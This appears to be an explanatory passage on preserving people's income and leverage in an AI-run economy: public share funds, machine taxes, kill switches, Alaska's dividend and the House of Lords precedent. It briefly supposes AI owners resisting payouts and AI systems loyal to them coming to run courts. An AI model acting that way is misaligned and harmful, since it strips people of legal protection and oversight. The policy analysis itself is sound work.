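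A government could give people shares instead of a basic income they could use to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why it might do so: many people might save too little, a large fund can invest more cheaply, and widespread ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners.

Growiec and colleagues insist that people must not be able to sell their shares. Russia's experience supports them. In the early 1990s, the government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many quickly sold their vouchers for cash, and a small group of businessmen came to own much of the country's industry. But a ban on sales is hard to enforce, since people could borrow against future dividends or privately promise to hand them over.

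The human share would also shrink if people spent their dividends while AI owners reinvested theirs, so a fund would need a regular supply of new shares. Syed and colleagues propose that companies receiving large public grants, public computing time or government contracts give 1 to 5 per cent of their equity to a public fund. If companies worth $20 trillion gave 3 per cent and the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each American would receive about $70 annually. An AI-owned company could avoid giving up shares by declining public support.

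The fund would also receive part of a tax on the value that machines add. To calculate the tax, officials would have to estimate how much of each product's value came from people, AI, robots and data. Companies would pay less if they retrained workers or created new kinds of jobs, which would give them a reason to relabel ordinary automation as help for their staff. Syed and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an example from urban logistics and outline a way to test it, but nobody has run such a system in a real economy.

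Kill switches would restore people's political leverage more directly than money does. People with no work left to withhold could shut down some of the machines instead, as strikers shut down a mine. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and building ways to destroy important equipment would carry immense risks. AI owners could also build machines without the switches, or pay people not to use them.

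### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a state-owned fund every year since 1982. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of Alaska's mineral royalties to go into the fund, which invests the money. Residents don't have to work or be poor to receive a payment, and children qualify too.

The first dividend was $1,000. Voters have strongly defended the payments. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than four fifths opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on state government. But in 2016, after falling oil prices left a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and residents received $1,022 each.

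The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. It ruled that the legislature must approve the dividend each year like other spending, even though a law sets a formula for it. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but legislators refused to pay them. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive, and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 payment bought less than a third as much as the first dividend had.

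Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund's principal but not the dividend. Politicians have left the principal alone and cut the dividend, which competes for money with schools and other services in a state without an income tax. Alaska shows that a payment unconnected to work can last for more than forty years, but also how easily legislators can shrink one. Alaskans who receive the dividend still vote and work, so their experience can't show what would happen if recipients lost the leverage that voting and working give them.

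### Whether a rule would outlast people's leverage

Governments already support pensioners, and Trammell and Ho explain how such support might last. Taxes fund both the support and the courts that punish anyone who cheats, so each taxpayer has a reason to keep paying as long as the others do. This system could continue after most people stop working, but Trammell and Ho warn that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end it.

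A payout requirement could be more durable if it were part of the law that first allowed AI systems to own property. Salib and Goldstein worry that giving AI systems rights might be hard to reverse once AI owners had become part of ordinary economic life. The same difficulty could protect the payouts. AI owners would have acquired all their wealth on the condition that they made them, and an AI owner that challenged this condition might cast doubt on its own right to that wealth. If a government introduced payouts later, AI owners could resist them as confiscation and would have more money to fight them with.

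It would also help if people received something they could withhold, such as a shareholder's vote. Shareholders can vote against a company's managers, while people who depend on a yearly payment can only ask legislators to continue it. But neither group would have much protection if AI systems loyal to the AI owners came to run the courts.

The legal power of Britain's landed aristocrats outlasted their economic importance. They could still veto new laws through the House of Lords decades after industry had overtaken farming. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that would have raised taxes on land and high incomes. After two elections, the government threatened to create enough new lords to outvote them, and in 1911 the Lords gave up their veto over tax bills. The aristocrats kept their estates, but the House of Commons could now tax them without the Lords' consent.
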